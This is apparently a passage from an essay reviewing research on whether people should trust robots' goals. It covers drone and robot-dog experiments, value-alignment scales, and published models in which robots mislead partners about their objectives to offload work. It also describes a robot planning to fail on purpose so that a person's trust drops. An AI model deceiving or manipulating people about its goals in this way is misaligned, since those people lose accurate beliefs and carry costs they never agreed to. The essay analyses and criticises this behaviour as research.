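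But Ryan's account of reliance omits one reason to care about motives. Besides deserving praise or blame, they help you predict what someone will do. A customer who learns that a salesman earns commission on the expensive model can predict his advice better than one who knows only how satisfied his past customers were. She can do this without believing in his good will or feeling betrayed when he recommends that model. The packer can likewise treat a robot's objective as a cause of its behaviour and use it to predict what the robot will do.

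### Goals without human motives

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a machine's goals without settling whether it has a mind. You can predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits or from how its program is supposed to work, but it is usually easier to treat the computer as a player that wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It works when it predicts behaviour well, and it adds nothing for a simple device like a thermostat, because you can already learn everything you want to know from its design.

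The stance helps the packer predict what the fast-driving robot will do. If she knows only that its gripper drops one carton in ten at high speed, she can't tell what it would do with a faster motor. If she thinks of it as wanting intact cartons and not caring about broken ones, she can predict that it will use the extra speed. Hancock and colleagues wrote in 2011 that people know at heart that they are dealing with the work of a remote human designer, but they expected machines to advance enough that attributing intentions to them would soon be justified.

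Dennett's argument shows that asking about a robot's goals can be reasonable even if Ryan is right that a robot can't betray anyone. Treating a robot as if it wants something doesn't give it good will or make it an appropriate target for blame, so Dennett's argument doesn't refute Ryan's.

Some philosophers go further and argue that AI can be trustworthy in the full sense. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, say that an AI is trustworthy for a task if the task is part of its function and it is disposed strongly enough to do it. On their account, this requires no human motive, because an AI's obligations come from its function, in the same way that a heart is supposed to pump blood.

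Much then depends on its function. The commentary *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* explains that an artefact can have two kinds of function. Its design function is what its designer meant it to do. Its etiological function is the effect that explains why such things continue to exist. For example, people keep making knives because knives cut. The two functions usually coincide, but they can differ.

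A warehouse robot's design function and its etiological function could easily differ. Suppose the designer meant the robot to deliver cartons carefully, but warehouses keep buying it because it delivers so many. Careful delivery is then its design function, while fast delivery may be its etiological one, and driving fast with glassware would fulfil only the etiological function. If the designer had only wanted as many intact deliveries as possible, the robot could fulfil its design function perfectly and still break some of the packer's glassware. Simion and Kelp's account lets people call a robot untrustworthy without pretending that it has feelings, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot's obligations include what the packer cares about. One way to solve this is to base the obligations on the job the robot has taken over, since everyone would expect a human carrier not to smash one box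 in ten.

### A well-meaning maker and the wrong objective

If only people deserve trust, the packer might look into the company that made the robot. Suppose she finds that the company is honest and competent. Before training the robot, it asked her how many points are lost when a carton breaks, and she said ten. The company wanted the robot to treat breakages just as she does, but it trained the robot from examples rather than writing its objective by hand.

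Robots that learn can end up with an objective that nobody chose. Suppose this one has learned to subtract only three points for each broken carton. If it drives fast, it delivers 27 intact cartons an hour and breaks three, for a score of 27 − 9 = 18. If it drives slowly, it breaks nothing and scores 20, so it drives slowly. The company's tests can't distinguish a penalty of three points from one of ten, because any penalty above about 2.3 makes the robot drive slowly.

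Then the mechanic fits the better gripper. The robot now scores an hour of fast driving at 28.5 − 4.5 = 24, which is more than the 20 it scores for slower driving, so it speeds up. By the packer's count, that hour is still worth only 13.5, less than the 20 she was getting before the repair.

Nobody in this story had bad motives, and the robot's record was perfect until the day its gripper improved. The packer's trust in the company was reasonable, but she couldn't tell from that how the robot would behave. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra may be a similar case in software, since OpenAI clearly didn't want a model that was worse at respecting users' limits.

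The maker's character still matters, because a responsible company will answer the packer's call, investigate and correct the penalty, while a careless one may blame the mechanic. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) says that trustworthy AI needs both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Requiring both is better than choosing between them, though "reliable" then has to cover what the robot will do after the next repair.

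### Which disagreements are only about words

Some of this dispute is about vocabulary. *Keep Trusting*, which defends the idea of trustworthy AI, notes that people use "trust" and "reliance" almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Dorsch and Deroy propose a useful test: if you can replace "trust" with "rely" without losing any meaning, you should say "rely".

The packer's two judgements pass that test. She can rely on the robot's gripper, but she can't rely on its objective to rate a broken carton as she does. Ryan could accept both statements, so "trust in goals" could be called "reliance on goals". She would still have to judge the gripper and the objective separately, because they need different repairs.

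Whether a robot that breaks glass is unreliable is also partly a matter of wording. If glassware counts as a relevant situation, Dorsch and Deroy would say that the towel-carrying robot was never reliable. A defender of goals would describe the same fault as an objective that was wrong all along.

They may still disagree about what to do before the first glassware arrives. A manager who goes by the record will give the robot the job, while one who asks what the robot is trading off will spend an afternoon testing it with cheap jars, at speeds where faster delivery risks breaking them. Dorsch and Deroy's definition could lead to the same test, but only if someone thinks of breakable cargo as a relevant situation, which asking about the robot's priorities helps them do.

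People also disagree about what to do after a breakage. On Ryan's and Bryson's view, the warehouse should find out who set the speed limit and who approved the robot for glassware. Someone concerned with the robot's goals would examine its objective. The warehouse can do both, and it needs to if it is to correct the robot's penalty for broken glass as well as decide who pays. With the well-meaning company, there may be nobody to blame, but the packer still needs the robot fixed, and the warehouse and the company need to have agreed in advance who covers the loss.

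The experiments that Hancock and colleagues pooled suggest that changing a robot's attributes can raise trust by about half a standard deviation. A company that only wants people to trust its robots might give the robots friendly faces and have them apologise for breakages. Ryan's argument counts against this, because the apology implies a good will that the robot doesn't have. The face also wouldn't help the packer judge the robot's goals, because it would be just as friendly if the robot's penalty for broken glass were zero. A more useful design would show her the penalty, so that she could see it was three when she had asked for ten.

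## What experiments show about how people decide to trust a robot

The experiments that Hancock and colleagues pooled in 2011 couldn't show whether people care about a robot's goals. Since then, a few researchers have varied a robot's goals directly, and others have varied the signs people use to infer them. Participants often considered a robot's apparent priorities when deciding whether to let it act. But some participants also trusted a robot dog that kept making mistakes, because it followed them around and danced when they did well.

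### Handing control to a drone

Xie and colleagues recruited 400 people online to play a game with a simulated drone. In each round the drone could visit one of two sites, and the player either let it choose or gave up some points to choose for it. Half the players believed that another person was steering the drone and half believed that it was a robot, although the same software ran it for everyone. Each player met only one kind of drone, which was either skilled or unskilled and either cautious or risk-taking.

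The game began with five rounds of searching for targets, and players saw how each one turned out. A skilled drone always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. An unskilled drone succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Players then moved on to two tasks in which they saw no results. Mapping used the same skill as searching but involved a different choice, between wide coverage and accuracy. Fire-fighting needed a new skill and involved a choice about risk, as searching had.

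At the end, players who thought they had worked with a robot said which of the four kinds it was. They identified its skill correctly about 79% of the time and its attitude to risk about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also carried the two judgements over to new tasks separately. On a 100-point scale, their ratings of the drone's skill shifted by 14 points between searching and mapping and by 17 between searching and fire-fighting, while their ratings of its priorities shifted by 22 points for mapping and 16 for fire-fighting.

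When a player rated the drone's skill ten points higher, stated trust was 4.2 points higher on average, compared with 1.8 points for the same increase in the intention rating. The figure for intention is hard to interpret because players in the search task rated how much the drone favoured riskier options, not whether they approved. A cautious player could therefore give a high rating to a drone whose priorities she disliked.

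### A shared taste for risk

The decision to hand over control shows more clearly whether players approved. Xie and colleagues fitted this model to it:

log-odds of handing over = 1.36 + 0.94*C* − 1.80*I* + 2.46*T* − 2.35*P* + 3.99(*P* × *I*)

Here *C* is the player's rating of the drone's skill and *I* the rating of its intention, both from 0 to 1. *T* is whatever part of the player's trust rating those two don't explain. *P* is 1 if the player would have picked the riskier site herself and 0 if not. (In the mapping task, *P* is 1 if she preferred accuracy.)

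The last term is an interaction, which means that the effect of the drone's priorities depends on the player's own. For a cautious player *P* is 0, so the term disappears and a higher *I* makes her less likely to hand over control. For a risk-taking player the effect of *I* is −1.80 + 3.99 = 2.19, so the same increase makes her more likely to. With *C* at 0.5 and *T* at 0, the model gives these chances of handing over:

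| | Drone seems cautious (*I* = 0.2) | Drone seems risk-taking (*I* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious player** | 81% | 60% |
| **Risk-taking player** | 48% | 77% |

Skill had a smaller effect. If a cautious player faces a cautious drone, raising the drone's skill rating from 0.2 to 0.8 increases her chance of handing over from 77% to 85%.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much worse the model became without each rating. They used AIC, a score that is higher for models that fit badly and adds two points for every term. Removing intention raised AIC by 84 points, while removing capability raised it by 39. Most of the difference is probably due to the interaction between the drone's priorities and the player's attitude to risk. Skill affected every player in the same direction, but the drone's priorities affected cautious and risk-taking players in opposite directions, which a model without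 intention can't represent.

The comparison isn't quite fair to capability, though, because Xie and colleagues appear to have removed three terms for intention and two for capability. They also report BIC, a similar score that adds about 7.6 points per term for 2,000 decisions, so each dropped term should separate the two scores by about 5.6 points. The gaps were 16.8 for intention and 11.2 for capability, which correspond to three terms and two.

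Players lost points for overriding the drone, so doing so was only worthwhile if it was about to pick the wrong site. A player who expected it to pick her site had no reason to override it. Someone who thinks reliability is enough could fairly explain the result this way, without mentioning good will, but even on this explanation, players were still using the drone's goals to predict what it would do. A model that contained only their overall trust rating predicted their decisions much worse than the full model, with an AIC 82 higher.

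The game also encouraged players to think about the drone's goals. Players read in the instructions that the drone might have different goals from theirs, and after each round they answered questions about its willingness to take risks. A packer who gets no such warning about a robot may never consider whether its goals differ from their own.

### Advice from a drone with different priorities

Xie and colleagues' drones had fixed priorities, but Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a drone that could adopt the priorities of the person working with it. They had 54 students search a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, the drone advised the student either to walk straight in or to spend about 15 seconds bringing up an armoured robot for protection. Students who met a gunman without protection lost health.

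The drone scored each option as *R* = −*w*ₕ*h* − *w*꜀*c*, where *h* is the health lost, *c* is the time lost, and the two weights add up to 1. Suppose an injury counts as 10 and the delay as 3. A drone with a health weight of 0.8 recommends the armoured robot whenever the chance of a gunman is above (0.2 × 3) / (0.8 × 10), or 7.5%. With a health weight of 0.3, the threshold is 70%. If the chance is 30%, the two drones give opposite advice, even if their sensors are equally good.

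Each student worked with three versions of the drone. One assumed that the student shared its priorities. Another learned the student's priorities from their choices and used them to predict what the student would do, but still based its advice on its own priorities. The third learned the student's priorities and adopted them. The learning drones started with a good estimate of what people like these students wanted in the first experiment, which had 30 students, and with no estimate in the second, which had 24.

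| | Assumes shared priorities | Learns them but keeps its own | Learns and adopts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, good starting estimate | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust, no starting estimate | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, no starting estimate (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance, no starting estimate | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting the student's priorities greatly increased trust when the drone's initial priorities weren't close to the student's, but made no difference when they were. Students responded to what the drone did with its knowledge of their priorities. Two drones learned those priorities, but the one that kept its own earned hardly more trust than the drone that learned nothing.

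Bhat and Shi found no statistically significant differences in team performance, even though they scored it by each student's own weighting of health and time. With only 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. Students still felt they had done better with the drone that adopted their priorities. People may simply trust advice they already agree with.

Adapting had one drawback. In the first experiment, students were less willing to rely on the adapting drone in future (an average rating of 3.7 on a seven-point scale) than on the one that assumed shared priorities (4.3). Bhat and Shi suspect that the adapting drone's small adjustments made it seem less predictable.

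*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports a simulation in which alignment mattered for trust when the task was high-risk. A simulated person follows whatever rule for trust the programmer wrote, so this result is a prediction to test on real people. It is plausible because the packer has much more reason to ask about her robot's priorities when it carries glass than when it carries towels.

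### Incompetence and bad faith

A robot can also lose trust when it fails someone, and how much it loses may depend on why it failed. In *Do Humans Trust Robots that Violate Moral Trust?*, Khavas and colleagues (2024) used an online search game to compare poor performance by a robot with a moral violation that had the same consequences for its human partner. The robot lost more trust after the moral violation.

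Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, found no such difference. Each of their 44 participants received $50 and lent between $1 and $13 a round to a partner, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes and then sent money back. The partner was either a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO, but in both cases the participant saw recordings. In the third and fourth rounds the partner failed in one of three ways:

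- In the ability condition, it ran into buildings and wandered into areas without boxes.
- In the benevolence condition, it mostly collected red boxes, which earned money for itself alone.
- In the integrity condition, it ran the maze well but returned less than it had promised.

The participant got the same amount back in each case. Running into buildings lowered ratings of the partner's ability the most, but ratings of its benevolence and integrity fell after every kind of failure, by amounts that did not differ significantly. Participants also cut their loans similarly whether the partner had been clumsy, selfish or dishonest. They may have inferred bad motives from clumsy running, or rated the partner lower on every trait once they had lost money.

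This is weak evidence that the reason for a failure doesn't matter. The study had three kinds of failure and two kinds of partner, so there were only about seven people in each combination. Even if the human and robot groups are pooled, a comparison of two kinds of failure has only about 15 people on each side. A comparison of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is larger than most effects in this field. Alarcon and colleagues accept that they may have had too few participants. They also say that a robot keeping money may have confused people, since robots have nothing to spend it on.

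Khavas and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide for now. However, Alarcon and colleagues' participants did treat the robot differently in one respect, risking more money with it than with the human partner after the failures. They also tended to rate the robot's integrity higher than the person's after a broken promise, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that people may not think a robot can betray them, and Ryan argues that they should believe it can't.

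### Robots that seem to care

Some researchers divide trust into cognitive trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and accurate, and affective trust, the feeling that it is supportive and caring. Cognitive trust is close to trust in the robot's competence. Affective trust overlaps with trust in its goals, because someone who cares about you presumably wants what is good for you, but it concerns how the robot makes people feel rather than what it is trying to achieve.

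*Trust Interplay*, by Manor, Parush and Erel, describes an experiment in which 30 students solved visual puzzles beside a robot that looked like a desk lamp. Seven of the ten students whose robot always answered correctly said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten whose robot mostly answered wrongly. But good answers didn't make the robot seem caring, since only one of the 30 students would have trusted it to be there for them when they needed support.

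Caring behaviour can make a robot seem competent. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to find cubes hidden outdoors. The dog found useful cubes for some students and usually failed to for others. It also followed some students around, dancing when they succeeded and hanging its head when they didn't, but kept its distance from others and ignored them. A hidden researcher controlled the dog.

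The students then solved puzzles after seeing the dog's suggested answers, five of which were wrong. Those who had worked with an attentive but incompetent dog copied its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one. Students whose dog was both incompetent and inattentive copied its answers less often. One student explained why they trusted a dog that made mistakes: "it made me feel that I could count on it".

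The students treated the dog's attentiveness as a reason to follow its advice, though it did not show whether the dog could solve puzzles. Attentiveness, like a friendly face, is also a poor guide to a robot's goals.

*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) tested a subtler sign of good values. Seventeen people worked with two talking robot heads. When describing a picture of a parent and child, one robot talked about how wonderful it is to have someone take care of you, and the other said it liked the pastel colours. Fourteen participants correctly identified which robot was more aware of human values, and on average they rated it as more loyal.

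People were no more willing to follow the robot that talked about values than the other robot. In the main task, they chose which of two words better fitted a set of pictures, heard the robots' choices, and then confirmed or changed their own. They changed 2.8% of their answers (three answers) when only the robot that talked about values disagreed, and 1.0% (one answer) when only the other robot did. These are far too few changes to compare. Pusceddu and colleagues had also chosen words that fitted the pictures about equally well, so better values gave a robot's opinion little advantage. When both robots disagreed with them, people changed 22.7% of their answers.

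### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers can't observe trust in goals directly, so they ask about it or infer it from what people do. Bhat and Shi used Muir's questionnaire, which was developed for automation, and also had participants rate their trust on a slider after every site. Alarcon and colleagues had participants rate their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity separately, using 17 statements from Mayer and colleagues' work. One statement was that the partner "really looks out for what is important to me".

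Ullman and Malle designed their Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust with robots in mind. People rate a robot on words such as "reliable" and "capable", which concern its performance, and "ethical" and "sincere", which concern its moral character. They can also say that a word doesn't fit. Without that option, a low score for sincerity could mean either that the robot seems deceitful or that the question makes no sense for a machine. Muir's operators didn't have this option when they had to rate a pump's responsibility.

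"Ethical" is still not the same as sharing a person's goals. A scrupulously honest robot might care much more about speed than the packer does. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, set out to measure whether people think an AI system shares their values, goals and preferences. They gathered 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier research, had seven experts judge the most promising ones, and tested those on about 600 people who had watched or read about AI systems at work. Thirteen items remained in the final scale, which has two parts:

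- **Value understanding** is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the person. One item is "can put itself in my shoes".
- **Value manifestation** is whether its actions and results reflect what matters to the person. One item is "led me away from what I wanted", which counts against the system.

The overall score is the average of the two parts, so it can hide a large difference between them. A system that scores 4.5 for understanding and 2 for manifestation gets 3.25, the same as one that scores 3.25 for both. Bhat and Shi's drone that learned a student's priorities but kept its own might well score high for understanding and low for manifestation, if the student could tell that it had learned them. Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting both parts.

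In tests of the scale, people rated a self-driving car 0.81 standard deviations higher on manifestation when it waited for oncoming traffic to stop than when it made a risky left turn. The difference was larger, at 0.96 standard deviations, between a travel assistant that planned a cheap trip to London, England, and one that mistook the destination for London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

The travel assistant's booking for the wrong London shows a problem with using the scale to judge goals. The mistake looks like a misunderstanding, which Christiano wouldn't call misalignment, but it counts as a failure of alignment on the scale. Manifestation scores also correlated more strongly with ratings of reliability and competence than with any other part of the trust questionnaire (*r* = 0.67). Hegemann and colleagues expected this, because both concern whether the system produces the results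 people want. But the packer therefore couldn't tell from a low score whether to repair the gripper or correct the objective.

The scale measures perceived alignment, because users can see only what a system does. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score on the scale may learn to appear to understand without understanding.

### What a game leaves out

Of the experiments with human participants described here, only those by Xie and colleagues and by Bhat and Shi varied the objectives that determined a machine's decisions. The others varied the machine's words, its manner or a prerecorded failure. Both experiments that varied objectives used simulated drones, so nobody has yet shown in this way that people respond to the objective of a physical robot working beside them.

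The stakes were also low. Xie and colleagues' players earned $3 for half an hour and had a chance of another $10. Bhat and Shi's students lost only health points when a gunman appeared. Someone holding up a shelf while a robot bolts it to the wall has more to lose and might think harder about whether the robot will stay, or might be too busy holding the shelf to think about it.

Self-reported trust may not match behaviour. In Xie and colleagues' game, players who thought a person was steering the drone said they trusted it more than the other group did, but both groups handed over control about equally often. Behaviour can be misleading too, because a player may take control out of curiosity, and a student may copy a robot dog because the puzzle is hard. The best experiments record both self-reports and behaviour, and also ask people for their reasons, as Manor and colleagues did in interviews.

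A stronger test would give packers physical robots with identical delivery records but different penalties for broken glass. The researchers could tell only some packers the penalty, then let each packer decide whether the robot should carry her own crockery. If only the packers who know the penalty is low withhold their crockery, they must be responding to the robot's goals, because the robots' records are the same. The experiment could also run for months to see whether a good record eventually makes packers stop caring about the penalty.

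### What people do and what they should do

The way people decide whether to trust a robot can mislead them. In Xie and colleagues' game, about a quarter of the players who thought they were working with a robot misjudged its attitude to risk.

People can also mistake caution for skill. Among players who thought a person was steering the drone, just over half of those with the unskilled, cautious drone called it skilled and cautious. Xie and colleagues point out that this drone tended to pick the safer site and so succeeded more often. A player who made this mistake would expect too much of the drone on a job with no safe option.

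Handing control to a drone that shares your taste for risk is sensible when only your own points are at stake, but harder to defend when someone else bears the loss. Suppose the warehouse manager cares mostly about speed. He might trust the fast-driving robot because its priorities match his, and give it glassware that the packer is responsible for. His trust would be justified by his own standard, but the packer would have good reason to object.

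In Alarcon and colleagues' maze game, people cut their loans by similar amounts whether their partner crashed into buildings or kept the winnings for itself. That made sense while every failure cost the same money, but it is not a good general rule. A partner that crashes may do well in a simpler maze, while a selfish one will probably keep the winnings in any maze. A lender who knows the next maze is easy should therefore lend to the clumsy partner again, but not to the selfish one.

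## How a robot with different goals can exploit a person's trust

The selfish partner in Alarcon and colleagues' maze game collected the red boxes in plain view, so anyone watching could tell it was acting for its own gain. A more capable partner might choose which actions people see. People infer a robot's goals from its actions, and a robot that accounts for this can profit by acting in misleading ways.

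A robot exploits a partner's trust when it does better by its own objective because she assumes it isn't trying to influence her. In several published models, misleading behaviour results from ordinary planning once the robot can predict how people will react to its actions, so nobody has to program it to deceive.

### A game in which only the robot knows both objectives

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, model work with a robot as a two-player game. At each step both players act at the same time, changing the state of the world, such as the number of plates on a table. Each player tries to earn as much reward as possible over the whole game, and a number θ sets each player's priorities. The robot knows both values of θ, while the human knows only her own and learns about the robot's by watching it.

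She learns by Bayes' rule. She starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every value the robot's θ might have, and updates it after each action:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × p(action | θ)

The last factor is how likely a robot with that θ would be to act as this one just did. To fill it in, she must assume something about how the robot chooses its actions, and the robot must guess what she assumes. Losey and Sadigh compare four versions:

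- A **conservative** robot plans as if the human already knew its objective. It therefore sees nothing to gain from a misleading action, and the two play a Nash equilibrium.
- An **optimistic** robot plans as if it could make the human believe in any objective it liked.
- A robot with a **rational** model of the human expects her to realise that it knows what she is unsure about, and that it may act to shape her beliefs.
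- A robot with a **trusting** model expects her to learn from its actions while assuming that it is conservative, and so has no wish to influence her.

Rational and trusting people use the same rule and differ only in what they put in for p(action | θ). Losey and Sadigh propose the trusting model because real people aren't completely rational. The model also makes the robot's planning easier, because a trusting person's next move depends on the state of the task, her own priorities and her current belief. The robot can track all three, so it can steer her much as it steers anything else in its surroundings.

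### One plate instead of two

In Losey and Sadigh's main example, a human and a robot set a table in two trips. Either can carry up to two plates per trip, but they can't both carry on the same trip. Both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other did the work. Each player's payoff is the final number of plates on the table, minus a penalty for each trip equal to θ times the square of the number of plates that player carries. The robot's θ is 0.2, so its penalty is 0.2 for carrying one plate and 0.8 for carrying two. The human's θ is 0.25, so her penalties are 0.25 and 1.

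Consider a robot that simply does what is best for itself on a single trip. One plate is worth 1 − θ to it and two plates are worth 2 − 4θ. Two plates are better than one if

2 − 4θ > 1 − θ, or θ < 1/3

and one plate is better than none if θ < 1. A robot that brings one plate must therefore have a cost between 1/3 and 1, if it isn't trying to influence anyone.

With a cost of 0.2, the robot should bring two plates each time. If it brings only one, a trusting human concludes that its cost is at least 1/3 and that a second plate is too much for it. If she started out thinking all costs from 0 to 1.5 were equally likely, she now thinks the same of costs from 1/3 to 1, and her average estimate is 2/3. Her own cost is low enough to make carrying two plates worthwhile, so on the second trip she brings two and the robot brings none.

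| Robot's approach | Robot carries | Human carries | Plates | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting model | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

Compared with the conservative robot, the robot that misleads the human saves 1.4 in effort but loses one plate, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.4. The human loses the same plate and also puts 1 in effort into carrying, so she is 2 worse off. The exploitation shifts work onto the human and also leaves the pair worse off overall, because the robot has to do its job badly to be convincing.

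The optimistic robot aims for a payoff of 4 but has no way to make the human believe what that payoff requires. The robot with the trusting model has to create the belief through an action the human can see. Bringing no plates on the first trip would make it look even less able to help, but at most two plates would then reach the table, so its payoff would be 2 instead of 2.8.

The human takes over partly because of an assumption about who does the job. Since the two can't carry together, either one doing the carrying can be an equilibrium. Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot carries when both costs are below 1/3. Letting a robot with a higher cost bring one more plate would be worth 1 to the human, the same as fetching two plates herself (2 − 1 = 1). She takes over because she expects a struggling robot to leave the job to her, but two real people setting a table might divide the work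 differently. Losey and Sadigh accept this limit and say a complete solution would have to allow for people and robots that expect different equilibria.

The two players want the same thing on the table and disagree only about who should do the work. That difference is much smaller than the one between the packer and a robot that ignores broken glass, but it is still enough to make misleading her worthwhile.

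### What suspicion can prevent

A rational human knows that a robot might bring one plate in order to mislead her. She can work out which robots would do it. A robot that brings two plates on both trips gets 4 − 8θ, and one that brings a single plate and then leaves the rest to her gets 3 − θ. The trick pays if

3 − θ > 4 − 8θ, or θ > 1/7

So she can infer from a single plate that the robot's cost is between 1/7 and 1. With the same even prior, her average estimate is 4/7, which is lower than the trusting human's 2/3 but well above 1/3, and she still carries the plates.

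Her reasoning is sound. Two-ninths of the costs between 1/7 and 1 lie below 1/3. So if she meets many robots that bring one plate, about 22% of them will be misleading her, and the other 78% will find a second plate too costly. The misleading robot succeeds because she can't tell it apart from the robots that need help, so she can't refuse it without refusing them as well.

The outcome changes when she starts with good information. Losey and Sadigh also tried a prior in which low costs were much more likely than high ones. One plate doesn't convince a rational human with this prior, because the robot is now more likely to be misleading her. Losey and Sadigh put her average estimate of the robot's cost at 0.22. The robot gains nothing from the trick and carries all four plates.

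| | Every cost equally likely | Low costs much more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting human** | Estimates 2/3 and takes over | Estimates 0.43 and takes over |
| **Rational human** | Estimates 4/7 and takes over | Estimates 0.22 and doesn't take over |

The trusting human can be exploited even when she has good information. She believes from the start that the robot's cost is probably low, but she also thinks no robot with a cost below 1/3 would bring a single plate, so she abandons her first belief when the robot brings one. In this example, a person needs both suspicion and prior knowledge to avoid being exploited.

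Advising people to be warier of robots may therefore do little by itself. A packer who suspects that her robot is leaving heavy cartons for her can't act on the suspicion unless she also knows roughly how much it can lift and how much its objective penalizes lifting. She could learn some of this from the maker, or by testing the robot when it has nothing to gain by pretending to struggle.

Whether the robot misleads her also depends on how heavily it weighs its own effort. With a θ of only 0.1, it would get 3.2 by carrying everything and 2.9 by misleading her, so it would carry everything.

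### Pulling a table the wrong way

Losey and Sadigh next simulated a human and a robot pushing a table towards a goal for ten seconds. Both aimed to bring the table to rest at the goal with little effort. The setting is "linear-quadratic", which means that the table's motion depends linearly on the forces and that penalties grow with the square of the error and of the force. The coefficient on the effort penalty averaged 5 for the robot and 1 for the human. The simulated human initially estimated the robot's coefficient at between 0.05 and 0.15, so she expected the robot to be far more willing to push than it was. She adjusted her estimate by comparing each of the robot's pushes with the one she expected.

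The conservative and optimistic robots always pushed the table towards the goal. The robot with the trusting model began by pulling it away from the goal. This quickly raised the human's estimate, and she took over most of the work. The robot used more total force than the other two but ended with the lowest cost, because the table finished closest to the goal. It pulled away from the goal less when the human learned quickly.

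Unlike in the plate example, the human's costs fell as well, probably because her first guess was so wrong. A conservative robot leaves her a share of the work that she doesn't realise is hers, and the strange pull at the start led her to expect that she would have to do more. Losey and Sadigh still describe the pull as misleading, since it made the robot look uninterested in the goal when it wanted the table there.

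The strategy can fail if the robot is wrong about the person. When the simulated human never changed her estimate, or expected the robot to repeat its last action, pulling the table away wasted effort, and the conservative and optimistic robots could do better. Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot unsure of its partner should assume she learns fast, because it will then send fewer of these wasteful signals.

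### Ten people and an unsteady pole

Losey and Sadigh ran a test in which ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a pole on a simulated cart that a virtual robot could also push. Both had the goal of keeping the pole upright, but the robot also earned a reward when the person did the balancing. In five trials, the robot helped at every step. In another five, it followed a fixed rule, inspired by the trusting model, of first pushing the pole off balance.

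The volunteers spent significantly more of the time controlling the cart when the robot unbalanced the pole, and the pole spent significantly less time upright. They also answered questions on a seven-point scale, where a higher score means more agreement:

| | Robot that always helped | Robot that unbalanced the pole |
|---|---|---|
| I understood what the robot wanted | 5.45 | 5.05 |
| The robot wanted the pole upright, as I did | 5.60 | 3.45 |
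| I adapted to the robot | 3.75 | 5.10 |

People felt they understood the second robot about as well as the first, with no statistically significant difference, but they wrongly thought it didn't want the pole upright. A person's confidence that she understands a robot's goals is evidently a poor guide to whether she actually understands them.

The other results are harder to interpret. A person has to work harder to save the pole when her partner knocks it sideways, whatever she believes about the partner's goals, so the extra effort doesn't show that the robot changed her behaviour by changing her beliefs. The volunteers' answers in the second row were also partly correct. One question asked whether the robot had a different objective from theirs, and it did, because it earned a reward for their involvement and they didn't.

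Losey and Sadigh see this kind of influence as useful. Rehabilitation robots often give too much help, and a stroke patient who lets the robot move her arm gets less exercise than she needs. A robot that seems unwilling may get her to do more of the work. Its objective would then match her goal for the treatment, even if it conflicts with what she wants in the moment.

The benefit doesn't depend on misleading her, though. A therapist can say "I'm going to help you less today", and a robot could say the same. Misleading her also has a drawback that the model leaves out, because the model ends when the table is set or the pole falls. A patient who finds out that her robot was only pretending to struggle may ignore it when its motor really is failing. She also can't tell from a weak push alone whether the robot is helping her recover or saving itself effort.

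### Robots that plan around trust

A robot can manipulate someone even when they have exactly the same goal. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that estimates how much a person trusts it and uses that estimate to plan. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when something important is hidden, in this case the person's trust. The robot infers that trust from whether the person lets it work or steps in.

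The task was to clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person could let it continue or pick up the object herself.

| | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottle** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Can** | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| **Glass** | 3 | −9 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the robot succeeds, the expected value of letting it take the glass is 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. The threshold is about 67% for the can and zero for a bottle. People should therefore let a robot they barely trust take the bottles but stop it from taking the glass.

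Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people online to learn how trust changes, then compared two robots that always succeeded. One ignored trust and went straight for the glass. The other cleared the bottles first to let trust grow, and left the glass until last. Among 201 people who worked with the robots online, those with the trust-building robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot arm, nobody stopped the trust-building robot from taking the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%. Teams with the trust-building robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

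This robot influenced people on purpose but didn't exploit them. It could do the job, so the trust it built was warranted, and each bottle it moved was accurate evidence of its skill.

Chen and colleagues then computed what the robot should do if it would drop the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try now has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the robot needs the person to step in. They gave it the option of failing on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. In the best plan they found, the robot reaches for the can first to see what the person does. If she steps in, her trust is already low enough that she will stop it from taking the glass. If she lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower her trust.

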